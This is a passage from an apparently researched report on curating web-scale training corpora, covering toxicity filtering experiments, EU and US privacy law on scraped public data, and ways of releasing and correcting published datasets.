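| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | Not reported |
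| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Filtering reduced the model's ability to recognise abuse, as Gao and colleagues would have expected, but it reduced toxic output far more. The results therefore don't support calling the approach unproductive, at least for a model without further training. A threshold of 0.7 cut toxic output by almost a quarter while reducing each ability by less than 2%.

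Some losses were larger than the average. On the hardest of the four recognition tests, in which people had written hateful text to fool a classifier, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 at the strictest threshold. On an easier test, it fell by less than one point. A model trained on heavily filtered data may therefore still recognise crude abuse but miss disguised abuse, which moderation systems most need help detecting.

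The word list did worse than the classifier. On C4, it removed about as much text as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.5 and did the same damage to recognition, but it reduced toxic output by only 26%, compared with 35% for the classifier. On the Pile, the two reduced toxic output by similar amounts, but the word list deleted 29% of the text and the classifier deleted 19%.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the lower scores on question answering might result from having less text. However, removing the least toxic 8% of C4 improved the scores, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Because each training run is expensive, they trained only one model for each version of the dataset, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

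A further problem is that Perspective both selected the text to remove and scored the output. If it wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, filtering will remove that dialect from the corpus, the model will write less of it, and the output's toxicity scores will fall. This could explain some of the reduction in toxic output. The word list, which doesn't depend on Perspective, also produced a clear reduction, so it provides a partial check.

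Filtering for quality had the opposite effect. Models trained only on text that resembled books and Wikipedia answered questions better but produced 7 to 11% more toxic text than the model trained on unfiltered text. A builder who filters only for quality may therefore end up with a more offensive model than if they had not filtered at all.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic content, because developers can reduce toxic output later by other means. That advice depends on the second prediction.

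### Training with more toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by deliberately adding abuse to the training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of ordinary text from C4. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%, and kept the amount of C4 the same. They trained each version twice.

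Li and colleagues start from the premise that a model stores each concept roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. They define a concept's entanglement as its greatest overlap with any other concept, measured by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the concept is independent of all the others, while 1 means it shares a direction with another concept, so suppressing either one also suppresses the other.

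In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, one group of concepts was highly entangled when it was rare in the training data, and became less entangled as researchers added more examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little abuse will store the concept mixed up with unrelated ones, and suppressing it will damage the model's other abilities.

Results from the larger models gave some support for this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model with none. More importantly, that model had more heads that were very good at detecting toxicity.

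The researchers then steered each model as it wrote, shifting the activity of 30 of its 384 attention heads away from the direction associated with toxicity. Without steering, the models became more toxic with every increase in 4chan text. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose, then increased again at higher shares. The best steered models were less toxic than the steered model trained on C4 alone, and kept more of their general ability than models the researchers had detoxified by other methods.

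This experiment is too narrow to settle whether builders should filter toxic text, though Li and colleagues call it a "definitive answer". Their smallest addition, 5%, is more than the share of Common Crawl pages that Mendu and colleagues judged toxic for any reason, and at least 15 times the share they attributed to hate and violence. The experiment shows that deliberately adding a lot of concentrated abuse can help, but not that leaving in the small, scattered amount found in a normal crawl has the same effect. The benefit also appears only if somebody steers the model. Without steering, the model is more abusive than it would have been without the added text.

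### Labelling or rewriting toxic text

A builder can also keep toxic text and change how the model learns from it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes labelling the text. A classifier scores each passage for safety. Software then inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe passages only, so that markers make up 5% of each unsafe passage's length. The model learns to associate the marker with unsafe content. When the model later writes an answer, the software considers several possible continuations and avoids those likely to be followed by the marker.

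Labelling offensive text conflicts with the view of Gao and colleagues because it deals with abuse through the training data, but it fits their main point that a model should see abuse to understand it. If a classifier wrongly flags a passage about warts, labelling the passage does much less damage than deleting it, because the model can still learn medicine from it. However, the model may also learn to treat warts as a dangerous subject. If the classifier flags text about gay or transgender people too often, the model could learn to avoid discussing them too.

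*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) instead rewrites toxic passages before training, trying to keep their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten text were substantially less toxic, wrote slightly worse, and did about as well on other tasks. Rewriting avoids the gaps that deletion leaves, but it makes the corpus a less accurate record of what people wrote. A linguist studying how people argue online would be reading a machine's polite paraphrases, and a moderator could not use the corpus to learn what abuse looks like.

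### Models trained to refuse

Most people now use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Longpre et al. and Li et al. studied small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their main results concern models without refusal training. Their results therefore don't transfer directly to current chatbots.

Filtering probably reduces toxic output less in a chatbot, because later training already suppresses most of it. Longpre and colleagues cite several studies in which such training reduced toxic output. Filtering's effect on recognition may last longer, since the filtered models were still behind after each model was fine-tuned on labelled examples of abuse. But a much larger model is also trained on far more news reports, court cases and articles about abuse, and might learn to recognise abuse from those. Nobody can tell from a model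 with 1.5 billion parameters how much that would help.

Refusal training also has limits. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on other text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but that certain prompts could still elicit it. Li and colleagues cite more recent work in which alignment training bypassed the mechanism that produces toxic text without removing it, so people could easily reactivate it, sometimes by accident. They see this as a reason to give the model a clearer concept of toxicity. It could equally be a reason to filter, especially for a model that anyone can download and retrain, since its developer can't keep later safeguards in place.

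Beam's developers used both approaches. After filtering the corpus, they trained one copy of the model for general ability and another for safety, then trained a final model to learn from both. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. To find out, a developer would have to train two large models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, give both the same refusal training, and compare how often each produces abuse, how well each recognises it, and how easily someone can undo its refusal training.

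### Filtering for the model and filtering for readers

If the aim is a model that doesn't produce abuse, deleting harmless text about particular groups matters more than missing a few insults among billions of pages, because the model then learns about those groups from whatever is left. A classifier with a fairly high threshold, around 0.7 to 0.9, is therefore better than a word list. Later training can deal with much of what the filter misses.

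However, filtering out offensive language will not make a model fair. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model pretrained on C4, which had already been filtered with the word list. They asked it 294,000 questions that forced it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4 itself, 73% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's bias, but if it did, changing the mix of sources would help more than deleting rude words.

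If people are to look through a dataset safely, every missed item matters, because somebody may open it. Mistaken deletions matter less, as long as plenty of similar material remains. Desai and colleagues discarded nearly 86,000 harmless pictures to remove about 1,100 pornographic ones, which was reasonable for a collection of 12 million. A builder should choose sources carefully, set a strict threshold and check a sample by hand. The exception is a dataset for people who study or moderate abuse, because they need the text that other readers want to avoid. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the model trained without the least toxic pages was best at recognising toxicity.

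A published text corpus usually has both developers who train on it and people who read the files, and no single threshold suits them all. Its builder can score the documents instead of deleting any, so that users can set their own limits. RedPajama-v2, a large pool of Common Crawl text that *Data Caricatures* used in its tests, comes with filtering measurements for this reason. Developers can then test several thresholds before training, but the scores don't help a reader who opens the files without applying a filter. The builder therefore still needs to remove contact details and threats against named people before sharing the corpus.

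## What the law says about data that is already public

Privacy laws differ on whether they still protect personal information once it is public. European Union law does, so a developer needs a legal basis to copy personal details from an open web page. Privacy acts in California and Oregon exempt much public information altogether, which can include forum posts.

### Public data under EU law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to personal data. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, defines this as any information about a living person who is "either identified or identifiable". Information that is already public can still be personal data, because the definition depends on whom the information is about. Collecting, storing and passing on personal data all count as processing,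 and whoever decides why and how to do these things must have a legal basis.

The *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) give the most detailed official account of how this applies to web-scale corpora. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public comment. They are not law, but national regulators normally enforce the GDPR in line with the Board's guidance.

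The draft is not yet final. Comments closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only version 1.0 on its consultation page. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, did not expect a final version before the end of 2026.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejects the idea that people consent to scraping by posting in public. It also denies that a website can consent on their behalf by failing to block crawlers, according to *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape*, an account of the Board's draft by the marketing news site PPC Land. Asking each person for consent is unrealistic, because developers usually have no contact with the people whose posts they copy.

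### Legitimate interest

That leaves legitimate interest, the basis private developers mostly rely on. To use it, a developer must be pursuing a legitimate interest and must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's own interests.

The first condition is easy to meet. The Board accepts building a chatbot or detecting fraud as legitimate interests, and the developer of a general-purpose model can cite a broader aim, such as commercial or scientific research.

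Necessity is harder to show, because the developer has to consider less intrusive ways of reaching the same result. Collecting from fewer sites may be crucial here, according to PPC Land. Evidence that a model works as well without some kind of personal data also counts against keeping that data. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's curators trained image models with and without blurred faces and found similar performance, so a developer with the same aims would struggle to explain why it needed the faces. Nobody has comparable evidence for names in a large text corpus, and a model meant to answer questions about public figures needs some of them.

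Whether data was already public matters mainly to the third condition, the balancing test. The developer's case is stronger if people could reasonably expect scraping, which depends on the kind of website, whether anyone could open the page, and what the site told its users. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) notes that growing public awareness of how companies use online data may also help, though not for every purpose.

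On the other side, the Board weighs the control people lose when a developer uses their words for a new purpose, often without their knowledge. It also worries that people will censor themselves if a model with web search could identify someone who meant to write anonymously. Location data, financial data and anything about children need particular care. Mistakes also need particular care because they are hard to correct: "once the model is trained, personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model".

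Two of the Board's examples show how the test might apply. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without extra protection for the speakers, fails the test. A company building a text system will generally pass if it uses only open sources where people clearly made the content public themselves, respects copyright restrictions, limits memorisation and publishes its sources.

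The builder of a general crawl can't rely on the second example alone, because they usually can't tell who published what. The builder might still pass the test by taking other precautions.

Developers must also tell people that they are using their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The Board would probably excuse a developer who had collected twenty years of posts without direct identifiers, but it would not excuse one who had collected two years of discussion among 5,000 people with their names and email addresses. Even an excused developer has to publish a privacy notice that lists its sources as fully as possible. Sidley adds that good practice may include a searchable list of the pages scraped. Such a list helps people find out whether a corpus contains their posts, though it may also lead strangers to details masked in the corpus.

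### Filters and excluded sites

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits developers to personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for their purpose. The European Data Protection Board accepts that developers can train on very large collections, but expects them to reduce the personal data at each stage.

Before collecting data, a developer should set precise criteria, consider synthetic data, and filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions. It should also skip websites that typically contain sensitive data, are mainly used by children, or clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards, it can search for items with a fixed format, such as social security and telephone numbers, and anonymise or pseudonymise other data. Pseudonymising means replacing identifying details with codes that someone with extra information could still reverse.

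Many corpus builders already search for personal information in some fixed formats. These searches miss most of what identifies people in forum posts, so the advice to exclude whole sites matters more.

Old crawls make it harder to exclude sites whose owners oppose scraping. Owners usually state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. Hong and colleagues note that Common Crawl obeys these files, but CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, before many sites began to disallow AI crawlers. CommonPool's download program doesn't check a site's current file, for what one of its developers called practical reasons. A corpus can therefore include many sites whose owners now object, even if crawlers were allowed to fetch every page at the time. To respect those objections, a builder would have to check the current files before training.

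### Sensitive data that a crawler picks up by accident

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals someone's health, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, among other categories, unless an exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

This exception is the closest EU law comes to accepting the prior-availability argument, but it is much narrower. The person concerned must have published the information, so the exception doesn't cover a leaked medical file or a stranger's gossip. The publication must also be clearly deliberate, which rules out a post that its author thought only friends could see. The exception removes only the special prohibition on sensitive data, so the developer still needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest.

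A crawler will inevitably collect sensitive data that fits no exception. For this problem, the Board turned to *GC and Others*, a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court about a search engine. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine's operator, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The Board thinks that similar reasoning may cover some scraping for AI. Sidley lists four conditions:

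- The processing resembles that of a search engine.
- The developer collects the sensitive data incidentally, not on purpose.
- It is genuinely difficult to know whether the data is there.
- The developer has strong measures to prevent both its collection and its spread.

A developer should filter data before collecting it, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any or someone requests deletion, test whether people can extract such data from the model, and monitor the model's output after release.

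Lawyers already disagree about how to read the draft. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, incidental processing is not necessarily unlawful, even without an Article 9 exception. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* stresses that the prohibition covers incidental processing too, but describes the ruling as a possible justification. The EDPB's summary gives some support to both readings. It states that scraping sensitive data requires an exception, then adds that the court's reasoning "can be relevant" to data collected incidentally, case by case.

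The comparison with a search engine is weakest for someone who publishes a text corpus, because downloaded copies still contain pages that a search engine would eventually drop. Publishing unfiltered medical details is also hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent their spread. A company that keeps its corpus private and filters its model's answers has a better case.

The duty to delete sensitive data on finding it also gives builders an incentive not to audit a corpus, because those who never look will find very little to delete. The other conditions limit this incentive, since a builder who hasn't looked can hardly claim to have strong measures in place. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues more broadly that the Board admits practical limits on what developers can do but doesn't always adjust its demands to match.

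### Objections from both sides

In comments announced on 30 October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, urged the Board to make the draft state more firmly when developers can't legally use scraped data for AI training, which EPIC said is "nearly always".

EPIC also objects that the Board's draft leaves out data brokers who scrape and hold datasets for others without intending to train models themselves. The draft covers private organisations that scrape data, or acquire a scraped dataset, to train generative AI. EPIC argues that the advice on what to do before scraping will therefore not reach the people who do much of the scraping.

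This matters for open corpora, whose builders often publish a collection without training a large model on it. Such a builder may fall outside the guidelines, but the GDPR can still apply. A developer who downloads the corpus becomes responsible for its own use of the data, and in principle the original scraper is not. The developer therefore can't assume that the builder has dealt with the legal problems. The builder also has no detailed guidance on publishing, and EPIC is right that the Board should provide it, whether or not nearly all scraping for AI is unlawful.

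The scraping industry's main objection concerns robots.txt. Sally-Anne Hinfey, the legal chief of Zyte, raises it in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*. Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it would lose potential business if more sites were off limits. Hinfey points out that robots.txt was made to manage automated traffic, that it cannot distinguish personal data from anything else, and that platforms, not their users, control it. A platform may bar AI crawlers even when someone posts there to reach as many people as possible.

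Hinfey is right that a platform's robots.txt file doesn't reveal what an individual wants. But the balancing test also depends on what people can reasonably expect, and a platform's rules affect that regardless of who wrote them. Robots.txt is not decisive by itself in the Board's example of a site where users could not expect scraping, because the site also uses CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and states that it doesn't allow its users' data to be used for AI.

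Hinfey's objection is stronger against the advice on data minimisation, under which a technical barrier alone is a reason to leave a site out. The Board repeated that advice in October in a four-page summary for developers (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*). The advice can be defended as a simple precaution, even though a site's owner may block crawlers for purely commercial reasons.

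### The Irish regulator

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has unusual influence over how companies apply these rules, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there. Its September 2026 report covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025 and describes a significant increase in AI cases, partly because of generative AI. Companies took part voluntarily, usually before launching a product, and the process was separate from formal investigations. Companies may therefore change their plans for training data without any public ruling that a smaller corpus builder could follow.

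The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes one such change. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained when users connected an AI agent to their email or messaging accounts. The Commission told them this would not comply with the GDPR, and they agreed not to do it. Several also committed not to train on sensitive data, though those discussions continue.

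The statement doesn't cover scraped public posts, so it is not a ruling on web-scale corpora, but one of its concerns also applies to them. The Commission objected partly because people who write to someone with an AI agent don't know that a company could process their messages. People whose relatives or neighbours describe them on a forum are in much the same position, although the forum post, unlike the message, is public.

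### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon make it easier to rely on legitimate interest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act is already in force, but the part on personal data is not. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on the personal data part on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

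The proposed text would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, expressly allowing developers to process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the German news site KIberblick, the balancing test and people's right to object would remain. Training data could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The second option would presumably be more useful to developers who have already trained a model, since someone building a text corpus can delete a document before publishing the corpus.

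EU governments rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But they would add a rule that pseudonymised data is not personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. That could help a developer who receives a corpus with names replaced by codes, though it would help much less with forum posts, because the story in a post often identifies someone even without a name.

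By contrast, the privacy group noyb argues in *AI*, a statement of October 2026, that the new article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Max Schrems, who speaks for the group, calls the change "digital expropriation". The group also says the safeguards in the text merely repeat duties that companies already have, which seems a fair criticism. But its main claim depends on regulators and courts treating the balance as settled in the developer's favour. If they still weigh each case, the change would mostly confirm what the Board already accepts.

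None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, and the European Parliament expects to agree on its own in February 2027. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Final negotiations can begin only after Parliament agrees on its position, so a builder deciding now has to work with the current GDPR.

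### Public data in California and Oregon

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so the rules depend largely on state law. The California Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. Publicly available information includes government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. It also includes information disclosed by someone the person shared it with, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. The Act separately excludes truthful information on matters of public concern that the business obtained lawfully.

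The Oregon Consumer Privacy Act similarly exempts government records, widely distributed media, and information that a company reasonably understood the person to have lawfully made public. It has no equivalent of California's rule about information that someone else passes on.

These exemptions have limits. A business in California can't treat biometric information, such as a faceprint, as publicly available if it collected the information without the person's knowledge. The word "lawfully" should exclude at least some leaked material. A photographed passport in CommonPool is also hard to describe as something its owner meant to make available to everyone, although a builder who has never looked at the picture may not know it is there. Neither act defines "widely distributed media". The phrase plainly covers a national newspaper, but it might not cover an open forum with forty regular readers.

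Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink what counts as publicly available, so that the law meaningfully limits AI built on indiscriminate scraping. Their audit shows why the present exemptions suit web-scale corpora poorly. It distinguishes the data subject, whom the information is about, from the data uploader, who put it online and may have done so without the subject's permission. An exemption for what people publish about themselves covers most of the résumés in the audit, because the subject uploaded them. It doesn't cover a caption someone else wrote about a sick child, so the corpus builder must rely on some other part of the exemption.

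The acts also differ in whom they cover. California's applies only to for-profit businesses that are fairly large or deal in many people's data, so it normally doesn't cover a university that publishes a corpus. Oregon's also covers many nonprofits.

### A neighbour's illness

Suppose a man writes on an open village forum that his neighbour, Ruth Calder, has Parkinson's disease and should not be driving. Calder told him about the illness in conversation and has never used the forum. A company then copies the post into a corpus as part of a general crawl.

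In the EU, the post is personal data because it names a living person. The company can't rely on consent, since neither Calder nor anyone entitled to act for her has given any. It would have to claim a legitimate interest, and the first difficulty would be showing that processing her name is necessary for that interest. A model can learn how people argue about driving without knowing Calder's name, so the company would have to explain why it couldn't remove the name. It could truthfully answer that software can't reliably tell a private person's name from a public figure's across billions of pages. A regulator might accept that for a general crawl, but not for a small collection of village forums that somebody could check.

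The balancing test is no easier. The forum may have told its users that others could scrape their posts, which affects what Calder could expect, but he never saw any such notice. The Board's favourable example concerns people who upload their own data, so it doesn't settle what a company owes to people others write about.

Because the post reveals an illness, Article 9 applies too. Calder did not make her illness public, so the "manifestly made public" exception does not apply. The company would have to rely on the reasoning in *GC and Others*. The company collected the post incidentally, and pattern filters can't recognise an illness described in ordinary words, so it meets two of the four conditions fairly well. But it would also need safeguards at every stage and would have to delete the post if Calder asked. If it had deliberately collected posts from a Parkinson's support forum, the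 argument would fail, because it could not plausibly call the medical details incidental.

In California, the company has a good chance of being exempt. The rule about information passed on by others may apply because Calder told her neighbour, unless she asked him to keep it to himself or tell only certain people. The company can't know whether she did, and the rule's wording leaves it unclear how much that matters. The company could also argue that the forum counts as widely distributed media.

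In Oregon, the company has only the second argument, which could depend on a small question about the forum's readership. If the argument succeeds, the act doesn't protect the information at all. If it fails, the post contains sensitive data about Calder's health, and the act requires a company to get her consent before processing it, which no crawler could do.

The result changes with the person who published the information, as the following table shows for a company that each law covers.

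| Who made the illness public | EU | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder, on an open page | Covered, but the exception for sensitive data probably applies | Exempt | Exempt |
| Her neighbour, on a village forum | Covered, with only the search engine reasoning to rely on | Probably exempt, unless she limited whom he could tell | Unclear |
| A court, in a public judgment | Covered, with the search engine reasoning again the likeliest defence | Exempt | Exempt |

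A builder who publishes one corpus for the whole world can't filter it differently for each user. If the GDPR covers the builder, the practical choice is to design the filters for the GDPR and ignore the American exemptions. A builder the GDPR doesn't cover has more freedom, but European developers who use the corpus will still have to comply with the GDPR.

### Offensive and illegal content

These laws do little to regulate offensive content as such. A crude insult aimed at no one in particular is not personal data, so the GDPR and the state acts usually don't stop a builder from keeping it. An insult aimed at a named person is personal data in the EU, but the rules protect that person's information and don't ban rudeness. Other laws cover threats, defamation and, in many European countries, incitement to hatred.

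Some material is illegal to hold, most clearly sexual images of children, even if it was already online or a corpus builder meant to document it for researchers. LAION had to remove even links to such images, and a builder who stores the images themselves takes a greater legal risk.

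## Releasing the corpus and correcting it afterwards

Filtering and release are separate choices. A builder can leave names and insults in a corpus but give it only to researchers who sign an agreement, or mask most of them and still not publish the corpus. The form of release also limits later corrections, because the builder cannot delete copies it has lost track of.

### Forms of release

| Form | What it prevents | What it costs |
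|---|---|---|
| Full text, open to everyone | Nothing, though outsiders can audit all of it | Deleted posts stay in circulation |
| Links only | New users getting material that someone has taken down | Links die, and every user has to scrape the sites again |
| Identifiers only, such as post numbers | The same, and the file itself contains nothing to read | Users depend on a platform or archive that may close |
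| Full text under an agreement | Anonymous and casual use | Running the gate takes work, and the builder can't see what users do with their copies |
| Tiers by sensitivity | Most users getting the most sensitive part | Someone has to find that part first |
| A cleaned version as the default | Most users getting the items the builder found | Cleaning can be slow, and missed items remain |
| No release | New copies of the corpus, though a model trained on it may still repeat some text | Outsiders can't check the corpus or repeat the research |

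Builders often combine several of these. For *Reclassification Is All You Missed*, Ravi, Nie and colleagues (2026) collected 3.9 million Reddit posts from 32 health communities to find people whose genetic test results might need a new interpretation. They plan to release no post text, only their code and a method for rebuilding the collection from Arctic Shift, a public Reddit archive that honours users' removal requests. If the archive deletes a post, later rebuilds of the collection will leave it out without any action by Ravi and colleagues.

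They do plan to release unsent messages that their software drafted to tell posters about a possible change. Each message names the poster's gene and describes how its classification changed. Only 123 cases reached this stage, so someone might be able to use those details to find the original post in the archive. A builder who withholds the text therefore also has to check what the accompanying files reveal.

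### Access under an agreement

In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) chose to distribute the text of 527 million Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023 about race, sexuality, age, disability, body weight and skin tone. They describe the Reddit archives they used as discontinued, so a list of post ID numbers without the text might soon have been useless to other researchers.

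The corpus's creators replaced every username with a random identifier and kept the table linking the two. Anyone who wants the corpus has to accept an agreement that allows only non-commercial research, restricts copying, and forbids identifying users or training generative AI. The project's website requires an email address and records when each person accepted.

The random identifiers give limited protection because each entry keeps Reddit's own number for the post. Someone could look up that number in another Reddit archive and find the username. Hemmatian and colleagues kept the numbers so researchers could reconstruct threads and check where posts came from, and they "do not claim that re-identification is technically prevented". Deleting the numbers would help, but someone could still find the post by searching for a distinctive sentence.

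The corpus lists an estimate of the US state or world region where each user lives, and a random identifier that stays the same across all their posts. Someone who identified the writer of one post about disability could therefore read everything else that person wrote in the corpus, including posts about their sexuality.

The agreement therefore has to be the main safeguard against misuse. It will probably deter a university researcher with a career to protect, but not someone who gives a false name and wants to find a former partner. The ban on training generative AI is also hard to enforce, since developers rarely disclose what they train on. Still, the builders have a record of who accepted the terms, which they would need to ask people to delete something.

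Hemmatian and colleagues trained a model to estimate where users live, using posts in which people said where they lived. They withheld those posts completely because they judged them too easy to trace. This is a simple form of tiering, and a builder of a web-scale corpus could do something similar by source, publishing encyclopaedias and official documents openly and requiring an agreement for access to forums and reviews.

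### Dropping whole conversations

The French government runs a website where people put questions to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project's team publishes them. A language model checks each conversation for personal or sensitive information, and if it finds any, the team leaves out the entire conversation and its votes. This removes about 5% of conversations. A public form lets people report anything the model missed.

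Termignon and colleagues decided against masking because it can miss items, distort the meaning, or leave a person identifiable from the rest of the conversation. Dropping the whole conversation avoids all three problems, provided the detector flags it.

Removing 5% of a chatbot dataset is a small loss, especially as many of the prompts are about science and schoolwork. The same rule would delete much of a relationship forum, and running a language model over a whole crawl costs too much, so the method is better suited to a small, sensitive source within a larger corpus.

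The team also offers the raw data, for research only, to people who request access on the hosting site Hugging Face. The filtered datasets require a request there too, but anyone can get them without one from the government's data portal. The requirement therefore doesn't keep anyone from the filtered data, but it lets the team see who is interested. By February, 778 people had requested access, which allowed the team to send them a survey. Of the 25 who replied, about a third were using the data to train models.

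### A cleaned version of data that is already everywhere

The builders of a new corpus can clean it before anyone has a copy, but researchers already had copies of RVL-CDIP when it was audited. They have used this collection of scanned pages since 2015 to test document classifiers. The pages come from American tobacco companies' internal files, which lawsuits had made public. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports sensitive personal data on 15,956 of the 400,000 pages (4%), including 2,342 social security numbers and 3,908 home addresses. Many of these are on the CVs and personnel forms of people who had no part in the lawsuits.

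The auditors replaced each item of personal information with an invented one of the same type, in a matching typeface. A false telephone number has a valid format, and a false postcode belongs to the state printed beside it. They chose this over black boxes because other researchers use some of these pages to test whether software can answer questions about a document, which is impossible if a box covers the answer. Invented numbers also make it harder for a reader to identify a real one that the auditors missed.

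The auditors then ran a classifier on 445 CVs before and after the change, and it gave each page the same label both times. By the rule of three, finding no changed labels in that sample implies that the change would alter the label on at most about 0.7% of such pages. The auditors concluded that researchers studying classification have no reason to prefer the originals, and they now distribute the cleaned version by default. They tested only classification, but that is the main task people use RVL-CDIP for.

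The original pages are still available elsewhere, and the auditors can't withdraw them. So they don't publish where on each page they found the sensitive items, since that list would lead people to the social security numbers in the originals. This gives only partial protection, because the cleaned pages keep the original file identifiers, and anyone with both versions can compare them to find what was removed. The auditors acknowledge that documenting the problem also draws attention to it. They think releasing the cleaned version does more good than harm, but "with less confidence than we would like".

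A cleaned default is still worthwhile because most people download whatever a project links to first. However, people had to read the pages by hand to clean them, which is feasible for 400,000 pages but not for a web crawl.

### Carrying deletions from one copy to the next

Suppose a woman deletes an old post about her depression and wants it removed from a published corpus too. The builder can delete it from the master copy in minutes, but the text may remain in Common Crawl, in other corpora drawn from the same snapshot, and on the computers of everyone who downloaded them.

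DCLM-Pool is designed so that some corrections don't require processing the whole corpus again. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the pool as 340 terabytes of text from 5.1 million Common Crawl files, covering 2013 to 2022, and acknowledges that it contains some personal information. Each file in the pool corresponds to exactly one Common Crawl file. If Common Crawl removes a page from one of its files, the pool's builders can extract the text of that file again and replace only its counterpart, which averages about 67 megabytes.

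This is a good design, but it depends on Common Crawl changing its old files, which *DataComp-LM* states it does periodically. Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, has since described a different practice in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). He writes that the organisation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, and that it instead leaves the affected page out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. If that is the whole procedure, the old files stay the same and DCLM-Pool has no deletions to copy. Changes to later crawls don't affect DCLM-Pool, because it stops at 2022.

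Hiding a page from the search tools has some value. Crawlback, a free website for investigating deleted pages, finds old versions through Common Crawl's index, so it shouldn't be able to find a page missing from the index. A developer who downloads the complete archive files will still get the page.

Even large publishers have struggled to find out whether Common Crawl has deleted their material. The *New York Times* asked for removal in July 2023, and in November its spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that two years later *The Atlantic* found many *Times* articles still in the archive. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and says the organisation has been open about how slow and complex removal is. He also points out that a search with no results doesn't show what the archive still stores. If so, the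 woman who deleted her post can't use the search tool to confirm that it has gone.

The dispute continued in April 2026, when the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for newspapers and magazines, sent Common Crawl a letter urging it to honour publishers' removal requests, as reported in Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Lawyers for another trade body followed in June. These complaints are about copyright, but the same archive files also hold forum posts, whose authors rarely have a trade body to represent them. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that Skrenta gave *The Atlantic* a blunter reply, saying that publishers who object to finding their work online should never have put it there. Whatever its merits as a reply to newspapers, this does not address people whose personal information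 was posted by someone else, such as a neighbour.

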